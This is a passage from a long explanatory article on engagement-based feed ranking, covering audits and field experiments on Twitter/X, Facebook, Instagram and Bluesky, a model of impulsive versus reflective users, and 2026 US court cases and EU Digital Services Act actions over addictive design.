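The gap between Democrats and Republicans raises the problem that an average over all users can suggest a bias that few of them experience. An earlier audit using Twitter's internal data concluded that the ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, tested this kind of conclusion in a simulation. They trained models on volunteers' likes and retweets, then used them to build feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. One version ranked tweets by predicted engagement, the other by time.

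When the researchers grouped users by political leaning, they found that the engagement ranking mostly showed each group more tweets from its own side than the chronological ranking did. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 31% fewer from the president's centrist party. Across all users, the engagement ranking showed tweets by far-right members about 70% more often, which, on its own, looks like a bias towards the far right.

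One exception was that far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, sometimes twice as much. Those politicians shared the users' hostility to elites, which a simple left-right scale doesn't capture.

The choice of measure could even reverse a result. Under engagement ranking, far-left users saw tweets from the left-wing party La France Insoumise 34% more often, but about 10% fewer of them saw any such tweets at all.

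The simulation models only likes and retweets and leaves out feedback loops, so its percentages may not match those on the real Twitter. Its lesson about grouping still applies to the 2023 audit, where the political effects mostly held for left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. The exception was that left-leaning users felt no better about their own side.

The length of the feed is a greater concern. In the simulation, engagement ranking reduced the variety of authors by 30% over sessions of realistic length, but comparing only the first ten tweets overstated the reduction as 40%. Milli and colleagues also used the first ten. Their results were similar with the first five, but a typical session is about 30 tweets.

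### From behaviour to preference

Engagement-based ranking relies on an argument that runs from what people do to what is good for them:

1. The user could have done something else, so watching or replying was a choice.
2. The choice shows that the user liked the post.
3. What the user likes in the moment is what they would want after thinking about it.
4. Someone who wanted this post will want more like it.
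5. A feed with more engagement is therefore a better feed for the user.

Each step is often true. Somebody who watches a bread video to the end usually chose to watch it, enjoyed it, doesn't regret it and would watch another. But the conclusion follows only if every step is true, and a recommender that selects for engagement will also recommend videos for which one of them is false.

An angry reply doesn't show that a person liked the post. People can also choose only from what the feed offers, so picking the least dull of five videos is little evidence of what they would have liked best. Wanting one video about a plane crash doesn't imply wanting ten. The hardest inference to check is from what people want in the moment to what they would want on later reflection, because viewing logs don't record regret.

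### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self decides whether to keep scrolling only when the current post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app.

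A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is still interested, and after each post it wants to continue with probability q. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Each post brings an average value v and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the posts keep hooking the impulsive self, which each does with probability p. These extra posts bring nothing and still cost W each. On average:

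Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In this example, W = 1 and v = 1.5. The first feed interests the reflective self for ten posts and never hooks the impulsive self.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.75 | 13 | 2.0 |
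| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0.0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 13 posts, but one is worth more than three times as much to the user as the other. An A/B test that measures session length would show no difference between them. If the platform raises p above about 0.833, the user's reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

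Content that is hard to stop watching can also be enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68, viewing 12 posts for a value of 9.7. Session length keeps rising past that point and peaks at about 24 posts, where the value is zero. Longer sessions therefore mean more value for the user up to 12 posts and less beyond that, but the session data don't show where the change happens.

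The platform in this model cares only about its users' welfare. It harms them because it believes longer sessions mean happier people, so replacing advertising with subscriptions wouldn't remove the harm. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of other data could help a platform tell which kind of content it has.

The model assumes that only the reflective self's wishes count and that people correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit. It leaves out habits that build up over months. It shows that longer use can mean lower value, but finding out how often this happens requires data on real users.

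### Reasons to distrust the answers

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, since an answer doesn't commit the person to anything and may not predict what they do. People may also give answers that make them look good. Some participants in the Twitter audit may have rejected angry political tweets because they were embarrassed to say they wanted them. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the timeline built from their answers kept the attacks on their opponents, which people trying to look good would also have rejected.

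Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this bias by having 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources than those in a feed built for engagement, and found the result more satisfying. However, people may choose worthier reading for others than they would want for themselves. The researchers also left out four people who showed no gap between words and behaviour, so the study is weak evidence of how common the gap is.

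A larger experiment compared the effects of recommending articles by each kind of preference. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained a model to predict each answer. They then gave 6,488 new participants an article chosen by one of the models or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

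| | Article people actually wanted | Article people ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People would also have paid 19% more for the service that followed their ideals. But the study used only one article from an imaginary company, and people who say they would come back may not do so.

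Enjoyment is a real benefit, and the articles people actually wanted provided more of it. Both models also beat random choice on every measure, so clicks carry information about what people value. So do likes and reposts on X, which matched users' values fairly well. Milli and colleagues don't propose abandoning engagement, since survey answers are scarce and engagement data are plentiful. They want platforms to give stated preferences more weight, which leaves open how much enjoyment a company should give up to serve a user's better intentions.

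### Telling Instagram what to show

Platforms have begun to let users say directly what they want to see. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, the "Your Algorithm" page has covered the main feed, Reels and Explore since 10 June 2026. The page shows an AI-written summary of the topics behind a person's recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. On Meta's July earnings call, Susan Li said that users could write these requests in ordinary language. Facebook has a similar tool, "Shape Your Feed".

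In a written request, people can express things they can't through clicks, such as "less news before bed" or "I'm no longer planning a wedding". Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, gave a related reason for the tool, quoted in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. He said people used to shape their feed by choosing whom to follow, but that this stopped working once recommendations took over, and the conversation with the system "became one-sided".

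There is little evidence so far that the new controls help. Li reported "over 80% retention" among people who used them, apparently on Facebook, but didn't define the figure or give a comparison. People who bother to instruct their feed are probably keen users, and many of them would have stayed anyway. Retention also doesn't measure satisfaction. Social Media Today's reporter expects that most people won't use the Instagram page at all, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which users struggled with such controls.

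Academic prototypes have produced better evidence that people can describe a feed they want and get it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users set how much weight a feed gave to each of Schwartz's values. The resulting feeds matched the users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. This doesn't show whether users would still like those feeds a month later. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", the same problem that appeared when the Twitter audit ranked tweets by what users said they wanted.

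Users' behaviour can also contradict their requests. Someone might ask Instagram for fewer football clips and then watch every one that appears. If the ranking gives more weight to what they watch than to what they asked for, the clips will be back within days.

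## Experiments on Facebook, X and Bluesky: what changing the ranking does to people

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt right after reading individual tweets. To find out whether a ranking changes opinions or habits, researchers have to give randomly chosen users a different feed for days or months. Most of these experiments have taken place around American elections. Many measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

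### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In the autumn of 2020, academics working with Meta switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the apps and were less active while using them.

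They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant difference in affective polarisation, disagreement on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Related experiments on Meta's platforms had similar results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists tests that limited reshared posts, showed less content from like-minded sources or removed political ads. None of them detectably changed polarisation.

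Partway through the 2020 study, Facebook turned on emergency "break glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 response in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the feeds of the control group, which was still using the algorithm. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

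Suppose, for example, that 6% of posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources. The ranked feed normally has 7%, but the emergency measures cut that to 5%. An experiment run while the measures were in place would show that ranking reduces the share of posts from these sources, although it normally increases it.

The criticism mainly affects the findings about what people saw. It also means that the null result comes from comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, but it doesn't show that the normal algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes.

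### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

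Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could separately study the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
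| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every measure in the table, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. On all the policy and current news questions combined, people who switched to the algorithm were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation or party identification. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this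 reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and a follow lasts until the user cancels it, even if they turn the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

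This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where most participants had used ranked feeds for years. Removing the algorithm for three months would not change their friends, groups or followed pages.

The group that tested switching off the algorithm had about 3,760 people, three times as many as the other group, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. But the groups differed before the experiment began. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as how much people want to control what they see. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to a feed on the day they join.

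The conservative direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, months after Elon Musk bought it. An algorithm that favoured posts from the left, or from both sides equally, might have had a different effect.

### Less hostility in the feed

Moving someone to a chronological feed changes the politics, news, entertainment and tone they see all at once, and some of these changes may cancel each other out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed on X, and a language model checked the political posts for eight features,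 such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two experiments, each with its own control group. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. It pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, which cut exposure to them by 91%, and added hostile posts in the other, which raised exposure by 23%.

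| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger, asked while scrolling (out of 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked while scrolling (out of 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The estimates of the effects on warmth are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. But two separate experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and together they are better evidence than either alone. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

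Seeing less hostility also makes people write less of it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 heavy desktop users, mostly through ads on Twitter. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them. It hid any text that a model predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion.

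The extension hid 7% of posts and comments, which lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. It didn't alter participants' own posts and comments, but these became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

### Building a different ranking

Bluesky, a smaller text-based network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how the university's William Brady and his colleagues used this to test three feeds on 2,000 active American users for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", ranked constructive posts higher, and ranked toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly lower.

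The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a post-election figure of 57.3% for political posts, so the figure of nearly 80% probably describes outrage.

The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team made no decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users, but the algorithm also directly ranked toxic posts lower, so a drop in toxicity was to be expected. A referee made the same objection before the experiment began, according to Nature's *Peer Review File*.

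The diversified feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based one, although the algorithm was supposed to promote them. The researchers found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that their software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, for instance by condemning a wrong and proposing a remedy, and outrage did well in the engagement-based feed. Constant posters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic ones than other people, so lowering their rank removed some of both.

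Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed also led users to think their network was more hostile to the other party. These users underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Brady suspects this is because toxic posts start arguments, which make it look as if everyone disapproves of the posts.

After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. What people posted, liked and shared did not differ significantly between the feeds. However, participants engaged with emotional or hostile posts so rarely that, for most types of these posts, the study could rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50% to 70%, and could easily have missed a fall of 20%.

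The researchers also excluded 359 people who had missed too many surveys and 166 who had used Bluesky too little. Losses were highest in the chronological group, but the difference between groups wasn't statistically significant, and looser exclusion rules gave similar results. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a network with more conservatives.

Stray and colleagues tested more rankings for longer and on larger platforms. Their browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

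- The first raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same but also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal defending a typically conservative view.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
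- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States that gap has grown by around 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The second and fifth rankings had the largest effects, 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, and were the only ones whose individual effects were significant. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

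The polarisation result warrants caution because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely, and because only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had also found a shift in that direction.

The new rankings also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse. Participants answered questions about whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or that was bad for the world. The combined score on these questions fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that added news was among the best at reducing polarisation but the worst for people's experience. The second ranking reduced polarisation about as much without a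 significant loss on this score, so reducing polarisation doesn't have to make people's experience worse.

### Why the results differ

A chronological feed didn't change affective polarisation on Facebook or X, but moving hostile posts down the feed on X did. The likely reason is that the extension removed nearly all hostile posts from view, whereas a chronological feed on X still contains plenty of them because people follow angry accounts.

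The studies also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties, which form over many years, are harder to change in seven weeks than opinions about a current event such as the war in Ukraine.

Effects this small are also easy to miss. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a simple comparison needs about 17,800 people in each group (16/0.03²) to reliably detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues could use fewer because they also used each person's answers from before the experiment. A smaller study that finds no significant change in polarisation may have had too few people to detect one.

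The effects also depend on the platform and the period. About half the posts in X feeds in 2023 were political, so changing the ranking there changes much of the political content users see. The effect will probably be smaller on someone who uses Facebook for family photos and a gardening group. Elections bring more political posts, and companies may change their systems during a study without telling anyone.

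All these experiments also have the problem of interference, because they changed the feeds of only a few people in each network. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, the people with the filter also wrote less toxic posts. If everyone had the same filter, there would be less toxicity to hide, and people might write even less of it.

Stray and colleagues therefore expect that polarisation would fall more if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. That is plausible, and creators do respond to ranking, as political parties did when they turned negative after Facebook's 2018 change. But creators could also learn to imitate whatever a new ranking rewards. If software scores posts for compassion, for example, some people will write compassionate-sounding posts to sell things.

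### What a calmer feed costs in engagement

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | Substantially less time |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off on X | −0.06 standard deviations, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down on X | No significant change in the earlier version |
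| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic text hidden | −1.3 minutes a day on Facebook |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit, +0.32 on X |

Platforms lose the most use when they give up personalised ranking altogether. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with randomly chosen posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but use fell by 35%. If the 27% refers to the number of toxic posts people saw, they saw fewer only because they used the app less, and the number they saw per hour rose by about 12% (0.73/0.65 = 1.12).

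Removing only toxic text reduces engagement much less, but the drop is still large for a platform. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, and the number of ads people saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A company that removes toxic text may therefore lose users to competitors that don't, but each company would probably lose less if all of them did it, because people would have fewer alternatives.

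People may not have valued the minutes they lost. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there was suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read further hateful posts than similar neutral ones. There was no such difference for posts that were merely profane, which people found more entertaining than the cleaner versions. Curiosity can make people click on a hateful post they would have preferred not to see, much like the impulsive self in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

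The studies that found no loss of engagement are weak evidence that there is none. The experiment that reduced hostile posts on X had about 360 people in each group, so it could easily miss changes smaller than roughly 0.21 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of daily sessions is as large as the mean, that threshold is a fall of about a fifth. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the final version of the study found slightly less time spent on X.

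The best evidence that a less divisive ranking can increase use is the gain on X in the experiment by Stray and colleagues. Four of the five rankings appeared to raise time on X, while the one that chose posts for both parties lowered it. X's own ranking may have been further than Facebook's or Reddit's from the one that would keep people on the platform longest. Some of the gain may also have come from people who moved from Facebook and Reddit, because the extension changed all three platforms at once.

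Facebook's loss of 0.37 minutes a day is trivial for one person but probably not for the company. Participants in the earlier toxicity experiment spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook in their desktop browsers. If people in the later study did the same, the loss was about 2.6%. Meta's largest single improvement to Reels ranking increased visits to Instagram by 0.15%. A company that values gains of that size will reject a change that reduces use by more than fifteen times as much, unless it has decided beforehand that lower polarisation is worth the loss.

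The loss might also shrink with time, as YouTube's did when it ranked tabloid-style videos lower. The test that hid toxic posts lasted only six weeks. Stray and colleagues ran their test for six months and think that is long enough for users to adjust, but Facebook's two-year test of weaker quality rules suggests some effects may take longer.

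## The legal cases over compulsive use: US trials and the EU's action on addictive design

Most experiments on feeds report averages over thousands of adults, but the American court cases of 2026 were largely about children and teenagers who, according to their lawyers, couldn't stop using the apps and became ill as a result. A single federal proceeding has gathered thousands of such cases since 2022, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). Judges in that proceeding and in California's state courts chose a few cases for early "bellwether" trials, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

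### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these trials took place in a state court in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps had contributed to her depression and anxiety. She also sued TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but both settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as the defendants.

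K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on features that keep people on an app, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and like counts. They confronted Mark Zuckerberg with old emails that set goals for increasing time spent, to show that Meta wanted long sessions. Zuckerberg said the company had since moved away from such goals, though Meta still presents growth in time spent to its investors as a success. Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s problems came from a troubled home life. YouTube's lawyers said the platform was closer to television than to a social network, and that she had spent little time on its short videos.

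On 25 March 2026 the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the danger, and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. In June the judge refused to overturn the award, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

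Neither company would notice $6 million. But if 2,000 similar claims ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion.

A substantial factor needn't be the main cause, so the jury could accept that K.G.M.'s home life had hurt her and still find against the companies. The jury also judged the design of each service as a whole, so the verdict doesn't show whether it would have reached the same result over the ranking or the endless feed alone.

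The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection. Meta settled with an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi at the end of October, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Two days later Snap settled with her and with a 16-year-old girl, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports.

### Design or speech

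American law gives platforms two strong defences. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website isn't liable as the publisher of what other people post. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects speech, including a publisher's choice of what to print. A plaintiff who claims that Instagram showed them harmful posts will therefore usually lose.

The plaintiffs responded by treating the app as a badly designed product, like a car with poor brakes. They argued that an endless feed hooks children whatever the posts are about, so the claim concerns the company's conduct rather than anyone's speech. The Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, accepted this theory and told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts K.G.M. saw.

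The companies replied that the distinction between a feed's design and its content is artificial. They argued that an endless feed of dull posts would not hold anyone for hours, so the posts must be what keeps people scrolling, and that choosing and arranging posts is what publishers do.

The dispute is over whether a feature has an effect separate from the content it delivers. An experiment could settle this for endless scrolling by showing two groups the same videos in the same order, but making one group tap a button after every 20. Any difference in viewing time would come from the button. Ranking can't be tested this way, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see. The recommender is therefore the hardest part of the design to challenge under this theory, even though it is probably what makes an endless feed worth scrolling through.

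In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing the federal cases, considered the alleged defects one at a time. She held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use. Claims about weak age checks, poor parental controls and accounts that are hard to delete could go ahead, because a company can fix those defects without changing what it publishes. She later allowed claims that Meta should have warned people about known risks, including the risks of features it couldn't be sued for designing.

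Other courts have ruled differently. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case over the death of a ten-year-old girl who attempted a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her, a federal appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. This is awkward for platforms, because relying on either Section 230 or the First Amendment would mean losing the other defence. But the ruling may not help plaintiffs much, since the First Amendment protects a company's own speech.

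In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a feed that carries out a platform's content rules is protected expression. The majority expressly declined to decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, which leaves the main question open. A feed ranked purely by predicted watch time comes close to that description. Real feeds also apply content rules, so the companies can argue that their feeds are protected however the Court answers that question.

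### New Mexico and the settlements

New Mexico's case against Meta was mostly about child safety. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual messages and content they received. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its apps were and ordered it to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. In a second stage, a judge ordered measures to protect young users and added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports a much larger judgment that October, which punished Meta for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and did not concern compulsive use.

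In August, four states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, as the first of 29 that had sued over consumer protection and the collection of children's data. The judge would have made the final ruling, with eight jurors advising. After about a week Meta settled with 47 states, including those with separate lawsuits. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, lists the main terms:

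- a firm cap on daily time for children, with pauses during use
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- stronger age checks and parental controls
- limits on features that invite comparison, such as like counts
- controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm

Press reports give slightly different totals for the settlement, from $16.68 billion (Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*) to "up to $17.1 billion" (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so $17 billion is about one month's revenue. Meta made the deal in the third quarter of 2026, when legal expenses contributed to a steep rise in its costs.

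Apart from the content controls, none of these terms affects how Meta ranks posts. A daily cap limits the time that better ranking can add, but only for children who reach the cap. A two-hour cap, for example, would not stop a new model from raising a teenager's use from 60 minutes a day to 70, and it would not limit the model's effects on adults.

TikTok's settlement with Alabama goes further on this point. Teenagers in the state will lose the customised For You page and get a two-hour daily limit and an overnight curfew, according to *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* (Mallon, 2026).

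| Case | Result | Bearing on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict, under appeal | No separate finding |
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million, then a further $567 million | Mainly child safety and misleading statements |
| 47 states and Meta | Settlement of about $17 billion | Time caps, notifications and age checks instead |
| Alabama and TikTok | Settlement of at least $100 million | Ends the customised feed for teenagers |

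New York and California passed laws in 2024 that regulate ranking directly, forbidding platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that choose posts using data about the user, so a teenager could still see the newest posts from followed accounts. NetChoice, the platforms' trade association, challenged California's law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rules as a whole, partly because some personalised feeds may not express a message of the company's own.

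### The European duties

European regulators can act against a platform without proving that its app made a particular person ill. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must look for "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing. They must do this every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and they must specifically consider how their recommenders contribute. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

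The duty to assess critical changes in advance suits a company that redesigns its app every few years better than one that constantly updates a recommender. Instagram was already launching more than ten model changes a week in 2025. A change that adds 0.1% to viewing time is hardly critical by itself, but a hundred such changes together might be. If a company assesses only the large changes beforehand, the rest aren't assessed until the yearly assessment, after users have lived with them for months.

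Platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (predicting people's interests from their personal data). This version can show, for example, the newest posts from followed accounts or videos that are popular in the user's country, and it doesn't have to be the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect users' choice of such a feed after finding that its apps kept returning people to the profiled one. Choosing this feed may also change less than people expect, since users who switched off X's algorithm in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues kept following the accounts it had led them to.

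### Three findings against TikTok and one against Meta

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, published preliminary findings on TikTok's "addictive design". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that endless scrolling rewards people with new videos until they continue on "autopilot". The Commission also objected to autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much minors watch at night and how often people open the app. In an ordinary A/B test, more frequent opens would count as a success. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

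In July, the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram or risk a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. That month, the Commission also issued a second set of findings against TikTok, about the protection of minors.

The third set, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how interacting with one type of video brings more of the same, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials believed this was the first time any regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The officials deliberately examined videos that broke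 neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A video about what somebody eats in a day is harmless on its own but may be harmful when a user sees several hundred in a row.

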